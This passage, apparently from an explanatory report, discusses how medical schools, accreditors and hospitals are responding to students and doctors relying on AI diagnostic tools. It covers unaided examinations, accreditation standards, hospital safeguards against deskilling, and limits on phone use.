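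The school should set a separate pass mark for each part instead of adding the marks together. If students needed 60% overall, Student B would pass with 25 correct diagnoses out of 40, although she got only 40% of the unaided cases right. But the school shouldn't hold her back on these results alone. If two equally able students each got 11 unaided cases right on average, their scores would still differ by six or more about one time in twelve by chance, so the school should test her on more cases first.

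An examination can show that Student B reasons poorly alone, but not why. She may have skipped the reasoning on every ward for two years, or she may have worked hard and found it difficult. Repeating the unaided part each year would help, because a student whose unaided marks stay flat while her assisted marks rise is probably relying on the tool. Supervisors could then ask her how she uses it. The school should also announce the unaided part well in advance to give students a reason to practise alone.

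### What accreditors require and others recommend

US medical schools must meet the standards of the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) to keep their accreditation. *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), which sets the LCME's standards for the 2027–28 academic year, requires schools to teach students to understand "the appropriate use of artificial intelligence" in diagnosis and treatment, and to teach evidence-based critical judgement. The LCME approved this wording after considering comments received up to January 2026.

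The standards don't define appropriate use, so a school could claim to comply whether it tells students to write a differential before opening a chatbot or lets them read the chatbot's list first. A more traditional requirement about assessment may do more to expose skipped reasoning. Schools must use a variety of measures, including direct observation, to assess skills such as taking a history and examining a patient, and a student can't easily consult a chatbot while an examiner is watching.

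Residencies answer to a different body, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME). On 8 September 2026 it published a proposed rewrite of its rules, *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), which would take effect in July 2028. CORD, an organisation of emergency medicine educators, gives 22 October as the deadline for comments in *ACGME New Program Requirements Released*. One clause would require programmes to give residents ready access to "decision support materials and evidence-based guidelines", whereas the present rule requires access to reference material. The new wording could cover a tool like OpenEvidence, but access alone doesn't determine whether a resident thinks before using it.

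The AAMC doesn't accredit medical schools, so a school can ignore its recommendations without losing accreditation. Its *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* offers a national framework of the skills learners need to use AI safely, and its *Develop Curricula Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* says that institutions "should" develop AI curricula with help from computer scientists, ethicists and learners. The World Health Organization can also only advise, but Britain's General Medical Council has the power to hold medical schools to its standards.

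Schools can be stricter with their own students than any of these bodies. The *School of Medicine Policy on Student Use of Generative AI in UME*, published by the American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine (AACOM), forbids students to use AI as a substitute for their own learning, analysis and reflection, on the grounds that in medical school the process of completing academic work matters as much as the final product. Teachers will find this rule hard to apply if they see only the final product.

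### What hospitals do

Hospitals have a direct interest in doctors being able to work without AI, because those who can't put patients at risk whenever it fails. Diaz reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (29 October 2026) that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Virginia Tech Carilion's ban on scribes for new residents is one example.

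Wachter also suggests that a hospital could switch its AI tools off from time to time, or program them to prompt clinicians occasionally for their own opinion before showing an answer. Prompting interrupts less work and leaves a record that a supervisor can read. If the prompt appeared in one case out of ten, a doctor who used the software for 20 patients a day would give two opinions. She wouldn't know in advance which two cases, so she would have some reason to think about all 20, but she could also wait to see whether the prompt appeared.

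Airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months, and Wachter would like medical AI to test or coach its users periodically too. The cheapest version for hospitals might be to have doctors diagnose a handful of old cases with known outcomes twice a year, without AI. Colonoscopy units could compare detection on days with and without AI. Without measurements like these, a hospital could not know whether its safeguards work.

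HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, reaches a similar conclusion out of concern about supply. It advises hospitals to have backup plans for working without AI, just as they have generators for power cuts. The backup for a diagnostic AI is a doctor, and the plan is of little use unless hospitals check that the doctor can diagnose without AI, as they test their generators.

### Teachers, time and phones

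Many medical schools were late to start teaching AI. A study cited by WBUR found that 14% of American medical schools had a curriculum on generative AI in 2024. Minor attributes the delay partly to an understandable reluctance to change courses that have produced good doctors. Penn LDI's *AI Pushes Medical Schools Into New Era But Are They Prepared* reports that panellists from Stanford, Northwestern and NYU saw an urgent need to improve teachers' own competence. UCSF's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes a programme that trains a group of teachers to help their colleagues.

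Schools don't have to write their own materials. AAMC's *Stanford AI in Medical Education* points them to an open library of lectures, exercises and slides that anyone can adapt, and Alice Walton School of Medicine in Arkansas already uses Stanford's curriculum. According to a note on the library, Stanford used versions of Claude to create it, so teachers should check the slides as carefully as they want students to check a chatbot's answers. Schools can use the slides to teach how LLMs work, but they still need local doctors to question students about their patients.

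Good examinations take time. If 100 students each went through eight 15-minute stations, examiners would need 200 hours, not counting the actors' time or any repeat tests. A school without that much time available could use fewer stations and have students diagnose more written cases in a supervised room. This would test how well they diagnose unaided, but not how well they question a patient.

Phones are the hardest problem for hospital rules. Stanford concedes in its policy that it can't strictly enforce restrictions on AI. The policy forbids students to enter confidential patient information into public tools, including ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, and directs them to Stanford's own secure chatbots when AI use is permitted. Such a rule gives a hospital some influence, because it can set up its own tool to prompt students for a differential first. But the policy allows anonymous descriptions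 in public tools, and a student can get a list of diagnoses from any of them by typing "breathless woman of 58 with a swollen calf".

Some students limit their own use of AI, and one told Wachter they would be an "AI vegan". Wachter is pleased that students worry about never-skilling but doesn't think schools can rely on that worry. He expects that teachers will have to tell the other students "eat your spinach", which will probably be more convincing if students know they will face an examination without AI.
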